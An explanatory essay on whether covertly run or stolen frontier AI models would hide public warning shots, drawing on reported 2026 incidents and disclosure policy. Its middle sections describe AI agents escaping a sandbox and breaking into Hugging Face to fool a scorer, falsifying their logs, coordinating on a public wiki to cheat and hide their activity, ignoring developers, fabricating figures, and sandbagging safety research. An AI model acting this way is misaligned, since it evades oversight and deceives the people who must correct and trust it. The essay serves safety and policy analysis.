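# Covertly run AI models and the disappearance of public warning shots

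## What is a warning shot, and what does it mean to run an AI model covertly?

In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an incident that falls short of catastrophe but gives people reason to expect a worse one of the same kind. Researchers have long disagreed about whether such incidents will come in time to be useful, but they have mostly assumed that the world would hear about it if an AI system did something alarming. That assumption could fail if someone secretly ran a powerful model, perhaps from a stolen copy. If the model misbehaved, whoever was running it might miss the incident, hide it, deny it or let others take the blame.

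### Models, developers and operators

A modern AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. The weights are stored in files, so people can copy them, and anyone with a copy can run the model. A report by the American research organisation RAND (2024) on protecting weights from theft defines a frontier model as one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but no longer is. A model becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and it can then take a series of actions on computers with little human direction. An agent repairing a program, for example, reads the code, edits the files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail.

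The developer is the organisation that trained the model, and the operator is whoever runs it. OpenAI is both for ChatGPT. The roles can also be lawfully separate, as when Fireworks AI, a Californian company, runs other developers' openly published models for paying customers. If a model is stolen, whoever runs the stolen copy becomes its operator against the developer's will.

Misaligned behaviour is anything a model does that its developer or operator did not intend and would not want. For example, Transformer's July 2026 article *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that OpenAI told an unreleased model to keep its results on a benchmark (a standard test) private, but the model hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. When a thief operates a stolen model, the thief and the developer want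 different things, and the thief's wishes are the ones that matter for judging whether anyone can control the model. If the model robs a bank on the thief's orders, it is a tool in an ordinary crime, but if the thief asked for something else, the robbery is evidence that AI can be hard to control.

### How alarming does a warning shot have to be?

The most demanding definition of a warning shot comes from Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development. In an online discussion early in the COVID-19 pandemic, he asked which events might make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, in governments and AI research for example, much more worried about existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future. By "substantial" he meant more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever politician,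 which escapes, tries to take over the world and gets no further than North Korea. He thought such events unlikely because he saw only a narrow range of ability between systems too weak to frighten anyone and systems strong enough to succeed, and a system in that range would probably realise it could not yet succeed and wait.

A respondent to Kokotajlo called this a high standard, which COVID-19 would probably not meet as a warning about worse pandemics. By a more normal standard, the respondent expected plenty of warnings, such as AI employees that embezzle, assistants that threaten their users, and AI soldiers that desert. Kokotajlo conceded much of this, agreeing that events that convince perhaps a tenth of sceptics deserve attention, and that a series of small incidents could have the same effect as a single large one and was much more likely. He still expected sceptics to dismiss an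 embezzling AI as an isolated case.

How serious an incident must be to count as a warning shot greatly affects how easily a covert operator could hide one. If only a failed bid for world power counts, the operator would have to conceal something on the scale of a war, which they could hardly do. Embezzlement by an AI model would be much easier to hide, because human thieves steal from banks every day and an incident of that size can go unnoticed among those thefts.

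Both of these standards judge an incident by how many people it persuades. Nobody can then recognise a warning shot until opinion has moved, and a warning that everyone ignores does not qualify, although there are real doubts about whether public incidents move opinion at all. Some later writers make publicity part of the definition. A hidden incident then cannot be a warning shot, which settles the question of how secrecy affects warnings by definition rather than by evidence. It seems better to define the term by the evidence an incident provides and to treat people's response separately, as the opening definition does. That evidence reaches only those who know of the incident. If a model copies itself out of a secret laboratory, only the laboratory's staff have been warned, and only if they noticed.

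### Three degrees of secrecy

Running an AI model covertly means hiding from the public either that it is being run or who is running it. The mildest form is routine. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, point out that each major commercial model spends months inside its company before release. Companies use the time for safety testing, but they also have a commercial reason to hold a model back, because a model that speeds up their own research would speed up a competitor's too. Delaney and Acharya describe the dangers of these internal models as invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors.

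The law does little to change that. OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, according to Transformer. When that article appeared, California's SB 53 was the only state law on internal use in force. It requires the largest developers to send regular risk reports to a state office, where a single adviser reviews them. An earlier draft would have made the reports public, but the companies fought that clause until legislators dropped it. In July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had intruded into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mackenzie Arnold, a commentator quoted by Transformer, judged that even this intrusion would seemingly not have been reportable.

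Still, outsiders can find a known company and hear from its employees. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a November 2026 story about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI, some of which had concealed how they reached their answers. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

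The way classification generally works suggests what a classified state programme would conceal. The state could admit to having a programme but keep everything the models do inside it secret. Staff would know their own part of the work and risk prison for describing it to a journalist. Some people outside the programme, such as legislators with security clearance, might have a right to ask questions, but they could not publish the answers.

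The most secret case is a stolen copy whose operator denies having it. This operator could not admit an incident without also admitting the theft. Even the developer may know that the weights are gone but not where anyone is running them. These degrees of secrecy can also combine. Delaney and Acharya argue that a rival state has most to gain from stealing a model before its release. Such a state would presumably run its copy inside a classified programme, so outsiders would have seen neither the copy nor the original.

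| | Operator's own staff | Victims | Intelligence services | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model in a known company | Many know the model and can read its logs | Can question or sue a named company, once they suspect it | Can ask the company, or try to spy on it | Knows the company, often not the model or its incidents |
| Classified state programme | Each person knows a part | Face a state that can refuse to answer | The state's own may know; foreign ones have to find out | May know that a programme exists, or nothing |
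| Stolen copy, possession denied | A few know where the model came from | See an attack by persons unknown | May learn of the theft and still not know how the model behaves | Knows of the theft at most |

### What a thief gains with the weights

When a customer uses a commercial model in the normal way, the model's weights stay on servers that the developer or a partner company controls. The customer sends a request to those servers, the model runs there, and only the answer comes back. The host can log the exchange, block certain requests and close the account. If the model does something strange, the host has a record and staff whose job is to read it.

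According to RAND, a thief who has a model's weights needs only two more things to run it. One is computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. More people inside a company know the architecture, and a thief might be able to work it out from the weights. The thief avoids the cost of training, reported at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and can use the model "without restrictions or monitoring", in RAND's words. The developer cannot switch the copy off, correct a fault in it, or consult a log when something goes wrong.

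### Has anyone done it?

As of December 2026, no developer or government has publicly confirmed that someone stole a frontier model's weights and ran them in secret. But RAND counted one case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The models were a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in 2024. The press covered both leaks, so they are precedents for losing control of weights but not for running a model covertly.

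The closest case in 2026 was at Fireworks AI, which suffered two break-ins in October. After discovering the first on 6 October, the company said it had found no evidence that the intruder reached any models, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). On 24 October intruders got into the company's development machines through an outside cloud provider. Accounts of what they took differ. Inc. Russia lists model weights among the compromised data, as does Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, refers to "datasets and other AI-related data". UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg story, mentions partially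 created models and connects them with the earlier break-in. Inc. Russia does not identify the weights, and since Fireworks specialises in open models, some may already have been free to download. The intruders probably stole weights, but nothing so far shows that they were frontier weights or that anyone has run them since.

Two other kinds of taking are much better documented and easy to confuse with weight theft. One is unauthorised use of a model that stays on its host's servers. In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* reports that a contractor's employee guessed the model's online location from Anthropic's naming habits, and that the group gave it only simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic would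 not notice and cut them off.

Criminals do the same thing on a larger scale with stolen access keys. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026), drawing on research by Google and its security firm Mandiant, describes one thief who made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly a million dollars. The resale service that this thief supplied has announced several outages, probably because victims found the intrusions and revoked the keys. Some victims discover the theft when they see the bill. If a thief runs stolen weights on his own machines, the victim has no key to revoke and receives no bill.

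The other is distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Developers commonly use it to make cheaper versions of their own models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, of distilling Claude without permission through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges. By September 2026, three US agencies were making a similar charge against six China-based companies, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation produces a new model with its own weights, which may resemble the original only in some respects. Like theft, it puts copied abilities beyond the original developer's control. But it doesn't have to hide who the operator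 is, since DeepSeek and Moonshot publish models under their own names.

### The argument, step by step

The worry that covert operation would remove public warnings rests on five premises.

1. A covertly run frontier model will sooner or later behave dangerously in a way its operator did not intend.
2. The operator will not publish the incident.
3. Outsiders will not identify it.
4. Safety arguments and policy need incidents of this kind.
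5. Operators who run their models openly will not supply enough of them.

If all five hold, covert operation costs the public warnings that it needs and cannot get elsewhere.

There is decent evidence that a stolen model could behave dangerously, at least when it works as an agent with wide access. A copy has the same weights as the original, so it starts with the same tendencies. Delaney and Acharya cite tests by Anthropic in which all 16 leading models engaged in deception and even blackmail when that helped them achieve their goals. A thief also lacks the developer's monitoring and its staff's experience with the model. However, a cautious thief might use the model only to write code on an isolated network, where misbehaviour would have little chance to escalate.

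An incident stays hidden only if the operator stays silent and outsiders fail to uncover it. These two factors determine its publication probability, the chance that it becomes publicly known and that people correctly describe it as AI misbehaviour. Investigators need a trace, which is any evidence of the model or the incident that reaches someone outside the operator's organisation. They would then attempt attribution, which means establishing whether an AI acted at all, which model it was, who ran it and whether the operator intended the act. A model fingerprint, a feature of the outputs or weights that helps to tell one model from another, can help identify the model but may not show what the operator intended. Partial attribution can still be useful, because an investigator who could show that an AI had acted against its operator's wishes could give a warning even without identifying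 the operator.

The last two premises concern the value of the warning shots that go missing. Someone who thinks laboratory tests and theory are enough to justify caution will reject the claim that policy needs incidents, and can accept all the claims about secrecy without much alarm. The comparative claim about open operators looks weak for 2026, when OpenAI twice in one week disclosed misbehaviour by models it had never released. It would look stronger if covertly run models became more capable than open ones, or if their operators gave them work that no company would admit to.

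## How did the AI incidents of 2026 become public?

In the best-known AI incidents of 2026, the company running the model either published the facts itself or confirmed what others had found, so these cases can't show directly what happens when an operator is determined to keep an incident secret. But a victim announced one of them before the operator knew it was responsible, and outside researchers uncovered another that the operator had kept quiet for weeks. These two cases give some idea of how much outsiders can find out without the operator's help.

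### The Hugging Face intrusion, day by day

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that it never meant to release. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models worked as agents inside a sandbox, a computing environment that OpenAI intended to keep off the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents got out on 8 July through Artifactory, a server that OpenAI had provided for fetching software packages. Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets, and the agents found its users' login credentials exposed on the web. Between 11 and 13 July they used these credentials, along with weaknesses in Hugging Face's software, to break into parts of its production systems and copy private data.

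Hugging Face detected the intrusion that week and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the whole attack to an autonomous system of AI agents. The company used its own AI models to analyse records of more than 17,000 events, but it did not know which model the attacker had used. It suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly published model that had none. Both possibilities point to a human attacker who had sent the agents.

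On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own models were responsible. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, but OpenAI's later written report gives the date as 17 July.

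On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual activity connected with Artifactory. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, and the staff who investigated saw no link to Hugging Face. They found that agents had been keeping material for their attacks in an account at an outside storage service. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials in that account and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two because it had seen its attacker take them. In its own investigation, it had also found the same storage account and the hostname (the network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's post and eight days after the intrusion ended, OpenAI publicly admitted that its models had carried out the attack.

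OpenAI was partly lucky to find out so soon. The agents' attack on OpenAI itself triggered the alert, and by the company's account that attack played no part in the one on Hugging Face. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the company might have found out only when Hugging Face followed up the hostname.

OpenAI had also missed several earlier chances. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through Artifactory and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but the on-call staff advised that it did not need to be stopped. In early July the agents overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working, and investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI believed it had then fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own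 systems before Hugging Face*. It resumed testing on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

### What would have come out if OpenAI had kept quiet?

To keep what it found on 19 and 20 July secret, OpenAI could not have acted on the stolen credentials, because its message to Hugging Face connected the two investigations. People would still have known from Hugging Face's post, which was already public, that AI agents had broken into a well-known company, but not that the agents came from a developer's test or that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face.

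Most readers would probably have concluded that criminals had begun to use AI agents. Hugging Face encouraged that reading by comparing the attack to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been forecasting. A criminal attack is a reason for companies to strengthen their defences. Readers would not have learned that the attack was misaligned behaviour during a test, which is also a reason for developers to change how they train and contain their models.

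They might not have misunderstood it for long, because Hugging Face's evidence already included the hostname and the storage account. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had noticed these details by 16 July, since OpenAI's report mentions them only in connection with the conversation of 20 July, but they gave investigators an obvious company to ask. Hugging Face had brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the attack to law enforcement, who can often compel a storage company to hand over records. At that point OpenAI would have had to refuse to answer or lie, rather than simply say nothing, and the employees who had handled the alert would have known the truth.

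Still, the hostname could have misled people. A company's server can turn up in an attack because someone else has taken control of it, and OpenAI had just written to Hugging Face as a worried customer. OpenAI could have claimed to be another victim of the same attacker, which would have been partly true, since the agents had taken over the server without permission. The storage account would not have settled the matter, because it belonged to an unrelated user whose credentials the agents had found. If a model were stolen, investigators could not count on a clue like the hostname, because an operator in hiding would presumably avoid running attacks through servers that bear its name.

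Most of what people now know about the agents' motives came from OpenAI's own records, and even a correct identification would not have revealed it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack.

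Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as set. They already knew how to produce the required answers by cheating, but they expected the automated scorer to check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. Hugging Face could see in its logs that someone was taking credentials and private data, which is also what a spy or a thief would do.

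OpenAI had considerable control over this investigation. It asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, and it could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators said that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. OpenAI's own report left out the exact prompt it had given the agents. The records were also slightly unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified some of their recorded actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they assessed, always on a small scale. A covert operator would have the same kind of records, but outsiders would have no way to ask for them.

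### Three break-ins that came to light only in a review

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began looking on 23 July for tests in which its model Claude had reached the internet when it should not have been able to. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations. Four of the six runs involved the same organisation, so Anthropic counts three incidents.

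All three happened in tests that Anthropic ran with Irregular, an Israeli security company. Claude's task was to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told it that everything was a simulation without internet access, but Claude did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In the first incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into the real company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the target was real but carried on. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library of Python packages. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it, including one at a security company, and Claude used credentials from that company to get further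 into its systems. In the third, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Anthropic identified the incidents, the earliest of which dated from April, on 24 July. It notified the three organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the victims, and neither had noticed anything. Without the review, these incidents would very likely have stayed unknown. Some traces existed outside Anthropic. For example, PyPI's security systems had automatically removed the package after about an hour, but they treated it as malicious software, which gave no reason to suspect that an AI company's test had gone wrong.

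The victims' ignorance of these attacks may not generalise to more serious ones. Claude used basic techniques, such as guessing weak passwords, and did limited damage, whereas Hugging Face noticed a much larger attack within days. Anthropic also considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been misinformed about where they were. That makes the incidents weaker evidence of dangerous tendencies than the Hugging Face attack, in which agents deliberately got round their restrictions. They still count as misaligned behaviour as defined here, since Anthropic neither intended nor wanted its models to attack real companies.

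Anthropic's review also shows that one public incident can lead to the disclosure of others. Without OpenAI's admission, Anthropic would have had less reason to go back through its tests, and its three incidents might have stayed in its logs. If a secret operator hides one incident, the public could therefore miss warnings from other incidents too.

Bloomberg reported in November that Meta and Google, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had disclosed hacking incidents during tests overseen by the contractor Irregular. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure. He said his company had not set up the barriers around the tests as intended, and that the problem took less than a day to fix once it came up. But Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew about the open connection in its tests until late July, about three months after the first incident. Lahav has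 given few technical details, and an 11,000-word blog post he published in August did not explain what had gone wrong.

These four companies' incidents involved the same contractor and apparently had the same cause, so their disclosures are weak evidence that each company would have found and published such a problem independently. Using a contractor also means that someone outside the developer knows about its tests, which anyone running a stolen model would have strong reason to avoid.

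### The incident that OpenAI did not announce

The incident that came closest to a real test of an operator's silence became public in September. The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in undisclosed AI breakout*, a Reuters story, describes how OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. Starting in May, the agents used it to exchange advice on cheating at their tasks, getting past OpenAI's restrictions and hiding what they were doing. They made more than 15,000 edits. The site's moderator began deleting pages in June, and the agents made backup copies.

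OpenAI officials had known about this for weeks without disclosing it, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Four people said some OpenAI investigators had wanted to investigate this kind of activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face incident and would not have belonged in its report on that incident. That explains the omission, but OpenAI could have published a separate report.

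Two outside researchers found the site anyway in late August, while searching the internet for signs of unauthorised agents. They were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader who had become an AI researcher. They recognised the edits as the work of AI because the edits were made quickly and focused on the sort of technical questions that companies use in tests. About half of the usernames, such as "OpenAIResearcher", suggested a connection with OpenAI. Much of the activity came from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, according to server logs. The researchers also saw that OpenAI employees had visited the site repeatedly after the agents had been there.

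They and two colleagues published their findings on 4 September as *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Willison (2026) discussed it the same day in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. OpenAI acknowledged the incident a day later. According to LBC's *Swarm of OpenAI agents hijacked wiki sites to use as messaging boards*, the company said that it needed to be more open and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment. OpenAI did not immediately explain why it had waited. Nolan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the episode renewed questions about the company's transparency.

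This is good evidence against the premise that outsiders will not identify an incident. Before OpenAI commented publicly, the researchers had established that AI agents were responsible and had made a strong case that the agents were OpenAI's. They could also argue that the company had not intended what the agents did, because the agents' messages discussed how to get round its rules.

The people who traced the activity to OpenAI had unusually good evidence. The agents wrote to each other in readable language on public pages, and many used OpenAI's name. A name alone proves little, because anyone can choose one, and Azure has many other customers. The visits by OpenAI staff were better evidence, but they happened because the company was investigating without taking much care to hide it. Reuters also had sources with knowledge of OpenAI's internal discussions. A secret operator could tell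 its investigators to disguise their visits, and it would probably have far fewer people who might talk. Even so, the activity was public from May until late August before anyone outside OpenAI connected it with the company.

Once researchers knew what to look for, they found more agent activity. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that they had discovered it on 12 more websites, some of it from before the period that the first report covered and some from after. They believed that these agents were separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had allowed the newly found agents to use the web. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes volunteers who kept finding new sites. If one of a secret operator's incidents became public in a similar way, researchers might then find the operator's earlier incidents too.

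### OpenAI's later disclosures

After the wiki story, OpenAI began to disclose incidents more regularly, including six on 16 September (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, an unreleased model had written itself instructions to ignore messages from its developers. In another, a model had searched GitHub for other people's exposed access keys and then invented earnings figures when it could not find the real ones. Agents had also uploaded files to public hosting services, in one case despite instructions to use only local files.

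A determined outsider might have found those uploads, but would have been unlikely to trace them to a misbehaving model. The instructions that the unreleased model wrote to itself never had to leave OpenAI's systems, so nobody outside could have reported that incident unless an employee disclosed it.

OpenAI also announced a procedure for future incidents. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which the safety and alignment teams then review. If a case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI promises to publish it within six business days, or 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, will take longer. OpenAI may publish a preliminary notice while it investigates, but security or legal obligations can delay the details. Employees who want an incident published and are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership.

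The procedure is voluntary, and OpenAI's own staff decide which incidents qualify and how much investigation they need. The slower track is defensible, because publishing details of a break-in before the victim has repaired its systems could help other attackers. But that track also means the fixed deadlines generally won't apply when a model has harmed someone outside the company. Nor do the deadlines cover incidents that OpenAI has not yet noticed.

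*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI published four more incidents, all from June, three of which it had not known about until August or September. OpenAI classed two of the four as critical. In one of those, a model got past the access controls of a government website, which OpenAI did not name, and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. An automated grader that was supposed to assess the model's work did not consistently flag a problem. In one of the less serious cases, on 26 June, a model made an unauthorised payment from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found online. OpenAI discovered this only in September, more than two months later, and published it in mid-October.

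The October additions brought the number of incidents on OpenAI's disclosure page to 19. Forlini dates the earliest to January, although Fried and Sabin had dated one of the six disclosed in September to the previous October. The most recent happened on 6 October, when a model that OpenAI used as a grader tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings, and it became public within ten days. OpenAI can evidently disclose an incident quickly when it spots the problem early and no third party has to fix anything.

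In November OpenAI reported that its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, had put less effort into safety research than into comparable work without saying so. According to the company's account, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, researchers noticed this although OpenAI's automated monitors had not flagged it. Inc. Russia dates the first complaints to late August, about ten weeks before OpenAI's report. Because Astra is a commercial product, outsiders could have compared its work on the two kinds of task themselves, which they could not do with a model that only a secret operator can use.

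The table below shows the number of days between the first known act in each incident and the incident's first publication. Where sources give only a month, the table shows the possible range.

| Incident | Who noticed | Who identified the operator | Days to publication | What would remain without the operator's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | The victim | OpenAI and the victim, by comparing evidence | 5 to the victim's post, 10 to OpenAI's admission | An attack by AI agents, with an OpenAI hostname and a storage account as clues |
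| Anthropic's three break-ins | Anthropic; neither victim it reached had noticed | Anthropic | 91–120 for the earliest | Unread logs and a malicious package that PyPI had removed |
| German wiki | A moderator deleted pages; researchers later recognised AI agents | Outside researchers | 96–126 | Nearly everything, including the agents' messages |
| OpenAI's six cases of September | OpenAI | OpenAI | About 230–350 for the oldest | A few uploaded files that nobody had connected with OpenAI |
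| OpenAI's four cases of October | OpenAI, three of them only in August or September | OpenAI | About 105–135 | Possibly a website's access logs and a cryptocurrency payment |
| GPT-6 Astra's weak safety research | OpenAI staff | Not in question, as OpenAI sells the model | About 70 from the first complaints | Whatever customers could find by testing the model |

### A ledger of public incidents

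Manifold Security, an AI security company, has compiled a broader list. According to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*, the list contained 59 incidents as of 30 October. It covers publicly reported cases from July 2025 to September 2026 in which an agent took a harmful action that its operator did not intend. These range from sandbox escapes to attacks through software that other companies rely on. For each case, Manifold measured the time from the agent's first action to disclosure and checked what was publicly known about the agent's setup, such as its model version and instructions.

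The median time to disclosure was 70 days. The exact model and version were public in only about seven of the 59 cases (12 per cent), and a full account of the root cause was public in about 14 (24 per cent). Outsiders usually can't tell which model was involved in a public incident, so it is hard to learn whether a problem is confined to one model or is getting worse with each new one.

Some delay is defensible. Jack Nelson, the security chief of the software company Ivanti, told IT Brew that companies may often need to warn their users before telling the public. Hal Lonas, the technology chief of the identity-checking company Trulioo, agreed that companies need time to fix weaknesses but thought 70 days was long.

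The true delay is probably longer than 70 days, because the ledger leaves out incidents that haven't become public yet. An incident from September 2026 could be in it by 30 October only if it became public within two months. Slower disclosures from that month will be added later, if at all, so the recent entries lower the median.

A bigger limitation is that the ledger contains only incidents that became public, so it can't be used to estimate how many stayed secret. Even if there were two secret incidents for every one listed, Manifold's median would still be 70 days.

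## Do public incidents change safety arguments and policy?

Keeping an incident secret deprives the public of something only if publishing it would have made a difference. An incident can be evidence, showing that a kind of failure is possible, how it happens and roughly how often. It can also be a political event that draws attention and gives people a reason to act now. It can be one without the other. A classified report might persuade the few officials who read it without creating public pressure, while a dramatic story can start a political row even if researchers learn nothing new from it.

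### What an incident adds to the argument

Before July 2026 there was already plenty of evidence that AI models cheat. The think tank CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026) cites METR's finding that at least one in six of frontier models' successes on its hardest tasks involved cheating. It also cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which every frontier model cheated or tried to. The Hugging Face intrusion then showed that agents would go as far as breaking into a real company to cheat, and that their developer could lose track of them while they did it. This new evidence was significant, but anyone who had taken the test results seriously needed to change their mind only a little.

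People also disagreed about what the incident showed. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue*, Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, blames careless test design and poor monitoring. David Krueger, an AI professor who campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), concludes that companies that can't contain their systems don't know what they are doing. Both could be right, but Korman's diagnosis is a reason to build better test environments, while Krueger's is a reason to stop building more capable models. Deciding between them requires details that usually only the operator has, such as the transcripts in which OpenAI's agents worked out how to fool the scorer.

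The operator's records also matter for estimating how often something happens. The six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 test runs work out at about one in 23,500, a rate nobody could have calculated without Anthropic's count of the runs. That rate doesn't show how often Claude would break into a real system if it had the chance, because in most of those runs it presumably had no internet access.

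A collection of incidents is more informative than a single one, which people can dismiss as a fluke. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) argues that a body of reports can show which failures recur, which safeguards catch them, and which alarming behaviours rarely lead to harm. Such a collection would omit a secret operator's incidents, so researchers who relied on it could underestimate how often badly supervised models fail.

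It is less clear that accidents change minds. In a study from before these events, the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues brought together people who disagreed about AI risk and asked what would change their estimates. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 0.1 per cent. They expected to raise it to 1 per cent if evaluators found a model that could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but only to 0.25 per cent if a series of AI incidents killed 100,000 people or did over $10 billion of damage. People can be wrong, though, about how they would react to a disaster.

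### How events open a policy window

Political scientists have studied the effect of disasters on policy for decades, mostly using a theory that John Kingdon published in 1984. As DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis summarise it, policymaking consists of three largely separate streams of activity. In the problem stream, people begin to see a situation as a problem that government should deal with. In the policy stream, specialists work out proposals, often long before anyone asks for them. The politics stream includes elections and changes in the public mood. New policy becomes likely when someone joins the three streams during a "policy window", which often closes quickly. A major event can open this window by making people see a problem, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains.

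Kingdon called such events focusing events, but he used the term loosely enough to include a powerful symbol or a politician's personal experience. *After Disaster*, Birkland's study of earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, defines it more narrowly: a focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or points to greater future harm, and becomes known to policymakers and the public at almost the same time. When everyone learns of an event at once, officials and companies have no head start in deciding what it means. An AI incident in a secret programme could be as sudden and harmful as an earthquake and still not meet this definition, because the public would learn of it late or never.

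Focusing events reliably attract attention, but what happens next varies. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most of the disasters and industrial accidents he examined changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Interest groups then often tried to expand the issue or contain it. Birkland (2018) is cautious about the idea that an event clarifies the real problem and so speeds up the right policy. An event also strengthens the arguments of anyone who already wants a particular policy. *Will there be warning shots?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book against building superintelligence, cites the September 11 attacks as an example. Some American officials already wanted to overthrow the government of Iraq, which was largely unrelated to the attacks, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

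### Which conditions fail when the operator is secret?

Researchers who want to halt work on superintelligence have listed the conditions an AI incident must meet to lead to effective action. It must come early enough, happen suddenly, make a strong impression and surprise people. People must also see AI as the cause and turn against AI development as a result, and someone must have a suitable policy ready. The researchers doubt that the incidents people usually imagine, such as a pandemic or an attack on critical infrastructure, would meet all these conditions, and they conclude that governments should not wait for an incident.

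Secrecy hardly affects some of these conditions. A power cut across a city is sudden and frightening whoever caused it. But its apparent cause might not surprise anyone, because people already know that hackers attack power grids. They would be surprised to learn that an AI did it without being told to, but a secret operator would hide that.

The condition that people see AI as the cause can be met even when they don't know whose AI it was, as happened for five days after Hugging Face announced its intrusion. In other cases, it is unclear whether AI was involved at all, as when a cyberattack disrupted water utilities in Minnesota in July 2026. Such uncertainty can prevent a response. The website If Anyone Builds It points out that scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and that most of the world has not restricted research that makes viruses more dangerous. It argues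 that even a small chance of a laboratory origin should have been enough to prompt restrictions.

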